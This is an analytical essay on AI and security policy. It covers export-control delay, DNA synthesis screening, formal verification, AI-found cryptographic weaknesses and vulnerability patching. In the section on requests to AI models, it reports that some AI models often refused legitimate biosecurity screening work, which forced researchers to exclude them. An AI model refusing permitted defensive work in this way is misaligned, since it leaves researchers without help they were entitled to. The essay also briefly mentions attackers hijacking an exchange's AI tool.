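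Supporters and skeptics of controls disagree much less when the goal is delay. Kapoor and Narayanan see some value in early testing of models, because it gives defenders more time, and describe Glasswing as important but insufficient. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to hold back new abilities for a year or two, which is close to her own position. The main disagreement is over permanent control, and there the figures on cost and open-weight models favor the skeptics. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that the eventual arrangement will look more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than like nonproliferation. If so, the protection of banknotes would be a better model than the control of plutonium, provided that the failures are small enough to tolerate.

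### Cyberattacks and biological attacks

Chips and model access are a chokepoint for cyberattacks only when an attack needs the newest AI abilities, and then for less than a year. Most attackers don't need those abilities. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC has described rely on old weaknesses and cheap open-weight models, and no restriction can recall a model that is already public. But a head start is unusually useful in computing, because software owners can use the same model to find flaws before attackers do. Releasing a model to defenders first is therefore a good policy even if the head start lasts only four months, though its value depends on how many flaws they can repair in that time.

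In biology, AI fails the definition at an earlier point because an attacker doesn't strictly have to use it, as Aum and the anthrax letters show. Because a novice may have no realistic alternative, restricting general chatbots could still matter, and developers' control over their closed models is worth keeping. But no public test has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on dangerous biology. If the lag is close to the general figure of three or four months, that is far too short to build up vaccines, hospitals and stocks of equipment. A more advanced model also can't simply repair the target, as it can with software. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favor attackers so heavily that even more advanced models wouldn't be enough for defense, and they want governments to prepare ways to restrict such abilities before they spread.

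That advice is reasonable even though permanent control is unlikely, because a pandemic could do so much more harm than most cyberattacks that even a short delay has some value. It applies best to abilities that still require a very large training run. Where a hundred rented chips are enough, a government has little to guard, and the remaining barriers are the physical ones of obtaining the material and having the skill and equipment to work with it.

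## How cheaply can a dangerous order or a flawed program be recognized?

If controls on chips and models only delay attackers, defenders also have to recognize an attack when it reaches them. That could mean spotting a DNA order that would help someone build a pathogen, or finding a flaw in a program before an intruder uses it. Shops make a comparable check when they look for counterfeit banknotes, which they do all day at almost no cost.

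Cashiers can spot counterfeit banknotes easily for three reasons. Genuine notes of the same series and denomination share a design, so a cashier only has to notice a difference. Feeling the paper and tilting the note takes seconds. A shop that accepts a fake loses the money, so it has a reason to check. DNA orders and ordinary programs lack at least one of these advantages, while cryptography comes close to having all three.

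### Checking the sequence

Biologists order an enormous variety of legitimate DNA sequences, many of them new, so screening software has no single genuine design to check orders against. Instead, it compares each order with a list of known dangers and clears whatever doesn't match, which lets through any danger missing from the list. A cashier can catch even a new kind of forged banknote by rejecting any note that differs from the genuine design.

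About 1,400 known viruses, bacteria and fungi cause disease in people, but only a small fraction threaten public health, agriculture or national security, according to IFP. As of June 2026, no government had specified in enough detail which sequences providers should flag, so providers were using different databases. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of providers, tool developers and scientists, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. NIST, which now has to maintain an official American list, could build on that work.

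The comparison itself is fast and cheap. Free tools check thousands of DNA letters a second, and *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.10 per gene-length order. The comparison can also be precise. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) reports a test of SecureDNA, a free screening system, on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that customers had ordered from American, European and Chinese providers. Every gene it refused was closely related to a listed hazard. Its developers estimated that it would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. They ran the test themselves, and it did not measure how many hazards the system missed.

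NIST measures both. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, the agency has run a test every month since August 2025. Providers get 1,000 sequences and mark each one "flag" or "no flag", and the score depends on 400 of them, half dangerous and half harmless. As of July 2026, the median provider caught 96.75% of the dangerous sequences, a leak rate of about 3%. The median accuracy, the share of all scored answers that were right, was 97.88%. Because the two halves are the same size, accuracy is the average of the share of dangerous sequences caught and the share of harmless ones cleared. If one provider had both median scores, it would have cleared

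2 × 0.9788 − 0.9675 ≈ 0.99

of the harmless sequences, for a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

Those are good results, but the providers knew they were being tested, and a company that doesn't screen has little reason to take part. A provider can also pass with many more false alarms than missed dangers. It must catch more than 95% of the dangerous sequences but needs an accuracy of only 75%, so a provider that caught 96% could wrongly flag over 40% of the harmless sequences and still pass.

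NIST has also placed real orders. In June 2025 it wanted pieces of the smallpox and mpox viruses to develop laboratory tests. The first provider flagged the order and asked for more information about the customer, so NIST sent the same request to others. Of twelve orders, nine led to some follow-up and three went through without any. NIST gives three possible reasons for the lack of follow-up: the provider didn't screen, its software judged the sequences safe, or it recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. Only the first two would be failures. Because NIST is a well-known and legitimate customer, orders in its own name can't show how a provider would treat a malicious one, which is a good reason for the new American policy to have NIST pose as an adversary.

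### Checking the customer

An order that matches the list deserves a second look but isn't necessarily malicious, since vaccine developers also need DNA from dangerous pathogens. Recent standards require providers to go beyond the usual identity check and establish a legitimate use only when the order contains a sequence of concern, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*.

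This second look accounts for most of the cost. The estimate that put sequence checks at £0.10 per order put customer checks at £0.95. For flagged orders alone, it put sequence checks at £0.53 and customer checks at £73. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) explains that software is cheap to use, but reviewing a flagged or ambiguous sequence generally takes a highly skilled person. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many commenters on earlier American guidance also called manual review of false positives the greatest cost of screening.

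*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification* tested whether AI could do some of this work. The researchers assembled profiles of 41 real scientists from around the world and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Five AI models with web search then carried out five checks on each profile:

- whether the customer works at the institution they name;
- whether that institution really does life-science research;
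- whether the email address belongs to it;
- whether the customer or the institution is on a sanctions list;
- whether either has published or patented related work.

Two specialists in customer screening did the same job by hand. A specialist took 15.6 minutes per customer, at a cost of $14.04. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to databases of publications and sanctions, took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18, including the time of a person who read its report and decided what to do with the order. The AI itself cost about 10 cents. The model made the right choice about whether to raise a concern 90.2% of the time, and the specialists did so 89.0% of the time. That gap is too small to tell them apart, because with 41 profiles the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least 10 to 14 percentage points.

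The comparison is slightly biased in the AI's favor. The researchers refined its instructions over several rounds but gave the specialists an earlier version and no training. The person who graded the answers could also tell which came from a model. Every profile belonged to someone with a public record, while real customers include students, technicians and start-ups with little online presence. Both the AI and the specialists would take longer to check them, and the burden would fall most heavily on researchers in poorer countries.

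Almost all the customers in the study were honest. In an extra test with one invented customer, all ten AI set-ups detected most of the warning signs, but eight accepted a false claim about the customer's institution. One case is too few to establish a failure rate, but it shows that 90% accuracy on honest researchers is little evidence of accuracy on people who lie.

The tenfold saving may also apply to only a small part of the total cost. The study stopped timing when the reviewer decided to ship the order, refuse it or ask for more information. It didn't count the correspondence that follows, which may explain why the other estimate for a flagged order is as high as £73, or nearly $100. If the two figures describe the same process, AI would save about $13 of that $100. But they come from different studies and may count different things, so the real saving could be much larger.

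If every provider in the world used SecureDNA and it refused 100 orders a day, reviewers would have 36,500 cases a year. At £73 per case, reviewing them would cost the whole industry a modest £2.7 million. But a single order costs $70 to $210, so reviewing a flagged order can cost a provider more than the customer pays for it. Unlike a shop that accepts a forged note, a provider that approves a dangerous order doesn't bear the loss.

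### Rare attackers and false alarms

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that providers receive a million orders a year and 100 come from people planning an attack. Software that catches 97% of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 1% of the others, close to the median results in NIST's test, would flag 97 malicious orders and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

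| | Malicious orders | Legitimate orders |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 97 | 9,999 |
| Cleared | 3 | 989,901 |

Only about one alarm in 104 is real. In general, if p is the share of orders that are malicious, s the share of those that the software catches and a the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · a).

If ten orders in the million were malicious instead of 100, about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. A reviewer could work for months without seeing a malicious order and would reasonably expect the next customer to be honest. If reviewers then wrongly approved one in ten of the malicious orders flagged, the two checks together would catch 0.97 × 0.9, or 87%, of malicious orders, and the share getting through would rise from 3% to 13%.

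Better software can flag fewer harmless sequences as dangerous, but it can't prevent the false alarm raised when a vaccine laboratory orders part of a dangerous virus. The sequence is the same whoever orders it, so only a check on the customer can help. Counterfeit money doesn't pose this problem, because a note is counterfeit whoever holds it.

### Dangers that are on no list

Matching works as long as dangerous DNA resembles DNA that someone has already listed. AI tools can now design working proteins that differ substantially from any in nature, and software that looks for similarity may not flag them. An October 2025 study in *Science* reported that screening tools could miss some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins, and developers have since updated the tools, as IFP notes.

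No one can list every possible variant in advance. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of building block, so a short one of 75 blocks has 20⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10⁹⁷, possible sequences, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues point out in *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) that very few of these sequences do anything useful. Even for a simple task such as sticking to another molecule, it may be fewer than one in 10¹¹. But one in 10¹¹ would still leave around 10⁸⁶ sequences, too many for any database to hold.

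Abel and colleagues, who include several developers of screening tools, propose that software should predict what a protein does instead of comparing its sequence with known ones. Prediction is much harder, because it requires working out how the chain folds, what the folded protein attaches to and what happens next inside a living cell. The measurements available to train such software come overwhelmingly from natural proteins and their close relatives, so nobody knows how well it would work on designs unlike these. Training data on the more dangerous functions could also help an attacker, so researchers can't simply publish it.

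One proposed shortcut is for a provider to ask only whether it can confidently rule out a particular harmful function in a protein, rather than work out everything the protein does. Providers would start with toxins, whose workings scientists understand comparatively well, then move on to the proteins that viruses use to enter cells. Functions that depend on the whole organism, such as suppressing the immune system, would come later.

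False alarms add up when a provider runs many narrow tests. Suppose it ran 50, and each wrongly flagged one harmless order in 1,000 (again invented numbers). If the errors were independent, 4.9% of harmless orders (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would trigger at least one alarm. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that large collections of separate models may scale poorly for this reason, and suggest using a smaller set to reach one overall judgment.

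For now, attackers have trouble predicting function too. NIST, working with Microsoft and the DNA provider Twist Bioscience, used safe proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones and found that AI-designed versions with the right predicted shape didn't necessarily work, so an attacker would have to make and test designs to find one that did. IFP concludes that AI-redesigned proteins are not the most pressing weakness in screening, particularly while some companies don't screen at all, but it expects the margin of safety to shrink. The journal version of *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* similarly states that screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, while advances in protein design gradually undermine it.

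### One flaw or none

If someone reports that a certain input makes a program crash or reveal a password, the developer can check the report in seconds by running the program with that input. The result leaves little room for dispute.

Showing that a program has no flaws means showing that it handles every possible input correctly. A program that reads just 16 characters of data can receive 2¹²⁸ different inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years. Developers test a sample instead. If 100 million random inputs caused no failures, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 33 million inputs would cause one. That is reassuring if the program's inputs arrive at random, but less so if an attacker is deliberately looking for the rare input that causes a failure.

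Most software, like DNA, has no genuine design to compare it with. The closest thing is a specification, an exact description of what the program should do. Formal verification replaces testing with a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification for every input. This has worked for decades, but it takes a lot of labor. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that it took about three person-years to prove the correctness of CompCert, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

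AI has greatly reduced the work of proving programs correct. Early in 2026, a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression program, in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. It then proved that the new version worked, according to Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a logic textbook into Lean and proved the translations correct. People did six very hard ones by hand in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. The company estimates that doing the whole job by hand would have taken more than two and a half person-years.

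A finished proof, like a banknote, is easy to check even when it was hard to produce. Lean uses a small program called a kernel to check each step, and Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of it. A customer can run one of them without trusting the developer or the AI that wrote the proof.

### What a proof leaves out

The guarantee covers exactly what the specification describes. The main theorem about the new zlib is short. For any data d, any compression level and any size limit m,

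decompress(compress(d, level), m) = d, provided that d is no larger than m.

The theorem shows that any file a user compresses will decompress unchanged, but it covers only files made by the program's own compressor. It doesn't establish what happens when the program opens a damaged or malicious file from somewhere else, which is what a security specialist would most want to know. Someone would have to think of another theorem to cover that case.

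A proof also doesn't cover the unverified parts of a program. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) describes a tester who used Claude to test the new program with automatically generated inputs. After 105 million runs, the tester had found two bugs, both in parts that nobody had verified. This is quite strong evidence that verification works where people apply it. It also shows that calling a whole product "verified" can be misleading, because its users depend on every part and on the hardware it runs on.

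*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that writing the specification and constructing the proof have both required immense human effort. AI has mostly reduced the effort of constructing the proof. Theorem Labs could generate its specifications automatically because the original textbook defined what a correct translation was. The same approach should work when a company rewrites an old program to behave the same way, though it would preserve any mistakes in the original design. For a new hospital records system, somebody still has to decide what "secure" means and write it down exactly. Programs with small, stable tasks, such as compression and encryption, are therefore much better candidates for verification than programs whose purpose changes often.

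### Cryptography is the closest thing to a banknote

A digital signature is a number that a sender calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it in a fraction of a second, and the check fails if even one letter of the message has changed. The method is a published standard, so there is a fixed design to check against. Computers check signatures automatically, on behalf of the person who would otherwise install a fake update or trust a fake website. Signatures therefore pass all three of the banknote's tests. A valid signature on an update shows who issued it, but the update may still be full of flaws.

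This security depends on mathematical problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. RSA, one of the most common systems, uses a large number N that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Multiplying p by q is easy, but recovering them from N gets rapidly harder as N grows. Nobody has proved that recovering them must be hard. Cryptographers trust such systems because many capable people have tried and failed to break them, and AI is now adding many more attempts.

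In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that could resist future quantum computers. If breaking a system took 2¹²⁸ steps, halving its key strength would reduce that to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Nobody had yet deployed it, so no users were at risk.

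RSA's security margin has also shrunk. On 3 September, Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, an 862-bit number from a public list of challenges (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, and anyone can multiply them to confirm the result. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made attacks on old 1024-bit keys cheaper (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Ordinary computers still cannot break keys of 2048 bits or more.

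A few weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack that weakens the mathematics behind two new quantum-resistant standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Anthropic described no practical break but said it was somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Two days later the US National Security Agency still urged a faster move to the new standards, and officials said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how even security experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was.

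On 5 December Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement with OpenAI to clear this up. Both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but these don't affect the quantum-resistant standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They are also unrelated to the result Anthropic had published that Monday. The advice to move to the quantum-resistant standards is therefore sound, though confidence in the mathematics behind two of them has fallen slightly.

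The companies are withholding their methods, which is prudent but makes their statement hard to check. Anyone can confirm that Weis factored RSA-896, but the public can't tell from the joint statement which systems have the newly found weaknesses or how serious they are. For that, it has to rely on the companies and the US government.

Cryptographic forgeries can be harder to detect than counterfeit money. Forged notes usually have defects, and a central bank's machines can catch some that a shop missed. But someone who recovers a secret key can produce signatures identical to the real ones, so no stricter check can catch them later. If the weakness is in the mathematics, it affects every user of the system at once. Easy checking is very useful while the system is secure but almost useless after a practical break, when the only remedy is to replace the system.

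### Requests to AI models

AI developers also have difficulty recognizing dangerous requests, because a request to find flaws in a program can be worded identically whether the person wants to repair them or exploit them. Signatories of an open letter on AI and cyber defense predicted that AI-driven attacks would increase as companies build models that are good at both attack and defense, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

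Refusing everything that looks dangerous would turn away many defenders. Researchers who tested AI on customer checks for biosecurity screening had to exclude OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, among others, because these models often refused the work on biosecurity grounds. Cryptographers may now face a similar problem. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, but they say in the same statement that a system earns trust through repeated attempts to break it.

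If attackers are a small minority of the people who ask about software flaws, most of the people an accurate filter blocks will still be defenders. The filter may also easily miss an attacker whose questions each look ordinary.

Developers have therefore begun to judge the user as well as the request. When OpenAI announced the wide release of its Astra model in September 2026, it at first limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This is similar to checking the customer behind a DNA order, and it has the same weakness, which is that some legitimate users have little proof that they are legitimate. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have only the program to show, and so may find it harder to qualify than a large bank with a security team. No one checks the users of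 an open-weight model, because they can run it themselves.

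## Can software be repaired faster than attackers exploit it?

Proving that an ordinary program has no flaws takes a great deal of work, so defenders have to keep finding and repairing them. Anyone, including attackers, can now use AI to find flaws. Whether this helps defenders depends mostly on how soon repairs reach the affected computers.

### Why there is so much to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The developer fixes it with a patch, which is a change to the program. The patch protects a computer only after someone installs it, so a flaw in a program with a million copies isn't fully fixed until the patch has been installed a million times. The owners of those copies range from banks with thousands of technical staff to clinics with none.

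Many owners don't know what code is in their software, because programmers build it out of shared components. One of these, Log4j, was in nearly every organization's systems when a serious flaw in it became public in 2021. Dontje (2026) recalls in *There's only so much code*, a post from Cisco's security research group Talos, that defenders had to find out whether they used Log4j before they could plan a response.

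Some equipment never gets repaired. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, found 495 that were newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, and 55 of them had been public for at least four years (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026). Manufacturers eventually stop issuing patches for old routers and firewalls, after which owners can only replace them or accept the risk.

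Attackers also have many kinds of software to choose from. Of the 495 vulnerabilities, 163 were in the software that runs websites, 68 in devices at the edge of a network, 44 in operating systems and 40 in server software (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Defenders can list the several hundred buildings that hold large quantities of nuclear material, but nobody has a list of every computer that runs an outdated website.

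### A year of record disclosures

Publicly listed vulnerabilities receive a CVE number. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new ones in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Both counts were more than double the 2025 total, with almost seven weeks of the year left. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI.

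Microsoft listed about 100 vulnerabilities a month before June. It fixed 206 in June and 622 in July, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Dontje gives 975 for September and 1,415 for October. Oracle fixed 1,449 in a single month.

AI can find a flaw and write a report on it in minutes, but a person who knows the program still has to decide whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and what a repair might break. The finder usually tells the developer privately and waits, often 90 days, before publishing. In Talos's view, large companies are coping with the volume of reports so far, while open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers, are getting more reports than they can handle.

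Lorenzo Stoakes helps maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. He told The Register that AI-generated work, which he used to see once a week, now makes up half of what he reviews. He has stopped offering reviews outside the areas he maintains. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that backlogs have forced some projects, including cURL, to close programs that paid outsiders for reporting flaws.

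### What has Glasswing repaired?

Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, is the clearest test of whether a head start leads to repairs. In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. By the end of June, VulnCheck could trace only 126 published CVEs to them, and attackers were known to have exploited one of those.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, and the company had marked 217 of them as fixed. In the eight weeks since the previous update, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, or nearly 800 findings for every fix. VulnCheck calls this a staggering failure.

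That verdict is too harsh, because the ledger leaves out a large part of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. It omits those that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The ledger also seems out of date even for open-source software, since VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November, about twice the number the ledger marked as fixed.

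The 217 fixes are therefore a minimum. Even so, the ledger is good evidence that open-source projects can't handle reports as fast as AI produces them. The quality of the reports matters too, and Anthropic's newer scanning service leaves more of the checking to the projects. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had to read all 34 of its published reports. They decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl is only one project.

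### Slow installation and hasty patches

Organizations have been getting slower at installing patches. The 2026 edition of the annual data breach report from Verizon, the American telecommunications company, includes patching records from more than 13,000 organizations. The records cover flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be used by attackers. According to CyberScoop, organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43.

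These figures predate the 2026 surge, since Verizon's data end in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). By then, exploitation had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon's researchers attributed this more to slow patching than to attackers using AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Organizations patched more than before, but the typical one also had about 50% more of these urgent flaws.

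Attackers can exploit a flaw much faster than organizations patch it. An autonomous AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust, a product that lets staff log in to company systems remotely. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more had joined within seven, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, citing research by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. If organizations patch at a steady rate and half of them finish by day 43, 94% are still exposed on day four.

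An obvious remedy is to install patches sooner. CISA now tells federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. In November, it set that deadline for a flaw in Drupal, a program for building websites, after attackers began to exploit it. *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scanner had discovered the flaw.

Patching quickly has its own risks, because a patch can break the system it is supposed to protect. In one week of November 2026, Microsoft's email failed in more than 70 countries, American authorities stopped flights nationwide, several large banks had trouble, and Apple's online services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and banking failures to botched patches (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*).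 The Homeland Security secretary said he was 98% certain that no cyberattack was involved and blamed new technology placed on top of very old systems (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*).

The evidence for the other outages is weaker. The companies and agencies gave ordinary explanations, such as a network upgrade, a router or a software release (Kuo 2026, *Patch Me If You Can*), and not every software release is a security patch.

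More patches would be expected to cause more outages even if each one were as safe as before. Suppose that each patch has a chance b of breaking something important, and that an organization installs n of them. The chance of at least one serious failure is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

If each patch has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a failure (an invented number), installing 100 patches a month gives a 10% chance of at least one failure, and installing 1,415 gives a 76% chance. Testing lowers the risk, but it takes time and staff. Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own employees and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos exposed, which a hospital can't do. AI might eventually test patches well enough to make fast installation safe, and that would probably help defenders more than finding another 10,000 flaws.

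### How many flaws do attackers use?

Most vulnerabilities are never known to have been exploited, so defenders may not need to fix all of them quickly. Talos found that attackers had used only three of the 975 that Microsoft listed in September. Flaws found by AI appear to be exploited at about the same rate as others. VulnCheck could confirm exploitation of 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers credit to AI, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% in general. The number exploited within a month of publication also held steady at roughly 200 per half-year, although far more flaws were available.

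VulnCheck concludes that AI has posed a real but modest danger, and that better models currently help defenders more than attackers. Its data support these conclusions for early 2026, with several caveats.

Attackers often first exploit a vulnerability long after it becomes public. Of the 495 vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's half-year count, 304 had been public for more than a month before the first known attack, and 148 for more than a year. Many of the flaws that AI found in the spring have therefore had little time to appear in the statistics, as VulnCheck acknowledges. The median delay fell from 120 days to 80, but this could happen even if attackers work no faster. When the number of new flaws doubles, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers are recent, and that alone shortens the median.

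Defenders also miss attacks. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines as decoys and saw attackers use 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities on them. Only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list. Even VulnCheck's larger count is a minimum, because a spy who enters a single company would never touch a decoy. Records of stolen plutonium are incomplete in the same way, since they omit thefts that nobody detected.

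The comparison between AI-found flaws and the rest is also less informative than it looks. The 1,061 flaws credited to AI equal only about 3% of the number of CVEs published in those six months. If AI is behind most of the increase, many of the "other" flaws are unlabeled AI discoveries. The rate for the labeled flaws is based on only 14 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

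Google's data suggest that flaws found by AI are more serious than average. Half of those Google identified would let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's computer, compared with 26% of other flaws (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at critical software.

Later counts show more growth than VulnCheck's first-half figures. They include Google's count and KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), which tallied additions to CISA's list.

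| What was counted | Earlier period | 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CVEs (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 in 2025 | 97,664 by 14 November | about +130% |
| Exploited, VulnCheck's count | about 450 in late 2025 | 495 by the end of June | +10% |
| Exploited, Google's count | 127 in 2025 | 141 by the end of August | +67% |
| Exploited, CISA's list | 224 by the same point in 2025 | 324 by 27 November | +45% |

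The three counts use different criteria, so some of the gap between them may not reflect a real difference. But all three show exploitation rising, though more slowly than disclosure. They also count flaws, not victims, so an attacker who uses one old flaw against a thousand websites adds one to these totals, or nothing if the flaw is already on the list. The British warning about old flaws being exploited on a far larger scale is therefore compatible with the modest rise in the table.

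Most of the growth in Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities comes from flaws that already had a patch. The monthly average rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Zero-days, which attackers use before the developer knows about them, rose from eight to 11 a month. That leaves an increase from about 2.5 to seven a month for patched flaws. Google suspects that attackers find it easier to have AI study published patches than to look for new flaws. If so, owners need to install each patch before attackers can use it to work out an exploit, and those who install it late are worse off than they were before AI.

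### Can the flaws run out?

Many security specialists hope that the surge is temporary because, as the title of the Talos post puts it, there is only so much code. AI is working through decades of neglected flaws in old and widely used software. Once developers fix those and use AI to check new code before release, fewer flaws should turn up. Earlier surges, which came when researchers learned to look for a new kind of flaw, eventually leveled off. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Fortune that he expects this one to follow a bell curve.

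The best sign of a peak comes from Linux, whose creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote in November that fixes in one part of the kernel were reportedly arriving faster than new reports. He thought the trend might be starting to reverse, though most other areas hadn't reached that point. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) says that in the same week a security executive at Anthropic predicted that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away. Neither forecast is strong evidence, because Torvalds is describing one well-staffed project and Anthropic sells tools for finding flaws.

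A comparison of independent searches would be more informative. If one team finds n₁ flaws in a program, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, then the total number is roughly

n₁ · n₂ / m.

Growing overlap between teams' findings suggests that few flaws are left to find. If two teams each find 1,000 flaws and 50 are the same, the estimated total is about 20,000. If 500 are the same, the estimate falls to 2,000. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger jumped from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, about 4% of all findings. But Anthropic updates the ledger in bulk, so the jump may reflect when the duplicates were entered rather than when they arose.

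The supply can't run out completely while programmers keep writing code. Suppose N flaws exist, defenders remove a share r of them each month, and new code adds g. The number stops changing when removals equal additions, which happens at

N = g / r.

If new code adds 1,000 flaws a month and defenders remove 5% of all existing flaws each month, the total settles at 20,000. Raising the removal rate to 20% lowers the total to 5,000. But AI also writes code, and if it quadrupled the number of new flaws as well, the total would return to 20,000. Defenders can make flaws much scarcer, as the argument from finite code claims. The argument is strongest for old programs that change slowly, and it holds only if AI improves repair by more than it increases the amount of faulty new code.

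Defenders increasingly have to protect AI products too. Google tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in these products in 2026, over half in software for coordinating AI agents. It could confirm exploitation of only a handful, while VulnCheck counted 28 exploited in the first half of the year. Companies often give AI products access to passwords and confidential data, so even a few break-ins can be expensive.

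Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the attackers' preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Faster patching might not have prevented the theft, because the attackers also deceived people.

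Defenders also cannot patch some devices. If software on ordinary computers improves, attackers can turn to old routers, industrial machines and flaws built into hardware, where finding the problem does little good without money for a replacement.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

Developers can also prevent many flaws at once. In older languages such as C and C++, programmers must make sure that a program reads and writes only the memory set aside for it, and a mistake can let an attacker take over the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all mistakes of this kind automatically. Google reported in 2024 that such mistakes had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its developers began writing most new code in memory-safe languages while leaving much of the old code as it was.

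Rewriting old code used to cost too much to consider, but AI is changing that. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language that leaves most memory safety to the programmer. With one engineer supervising Claude, the work took 11 days. Other projects with thorough tests could probably do the same, because the tests show whether the new version still behaves like the old one.

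How much safer such a rewrite is depends on how it is done, because Rust lets programmers switch off its protections in parts of a program, and a quick translation may rely on this heavily. A rewrite also doesn't protect a computer until the owner installs it.

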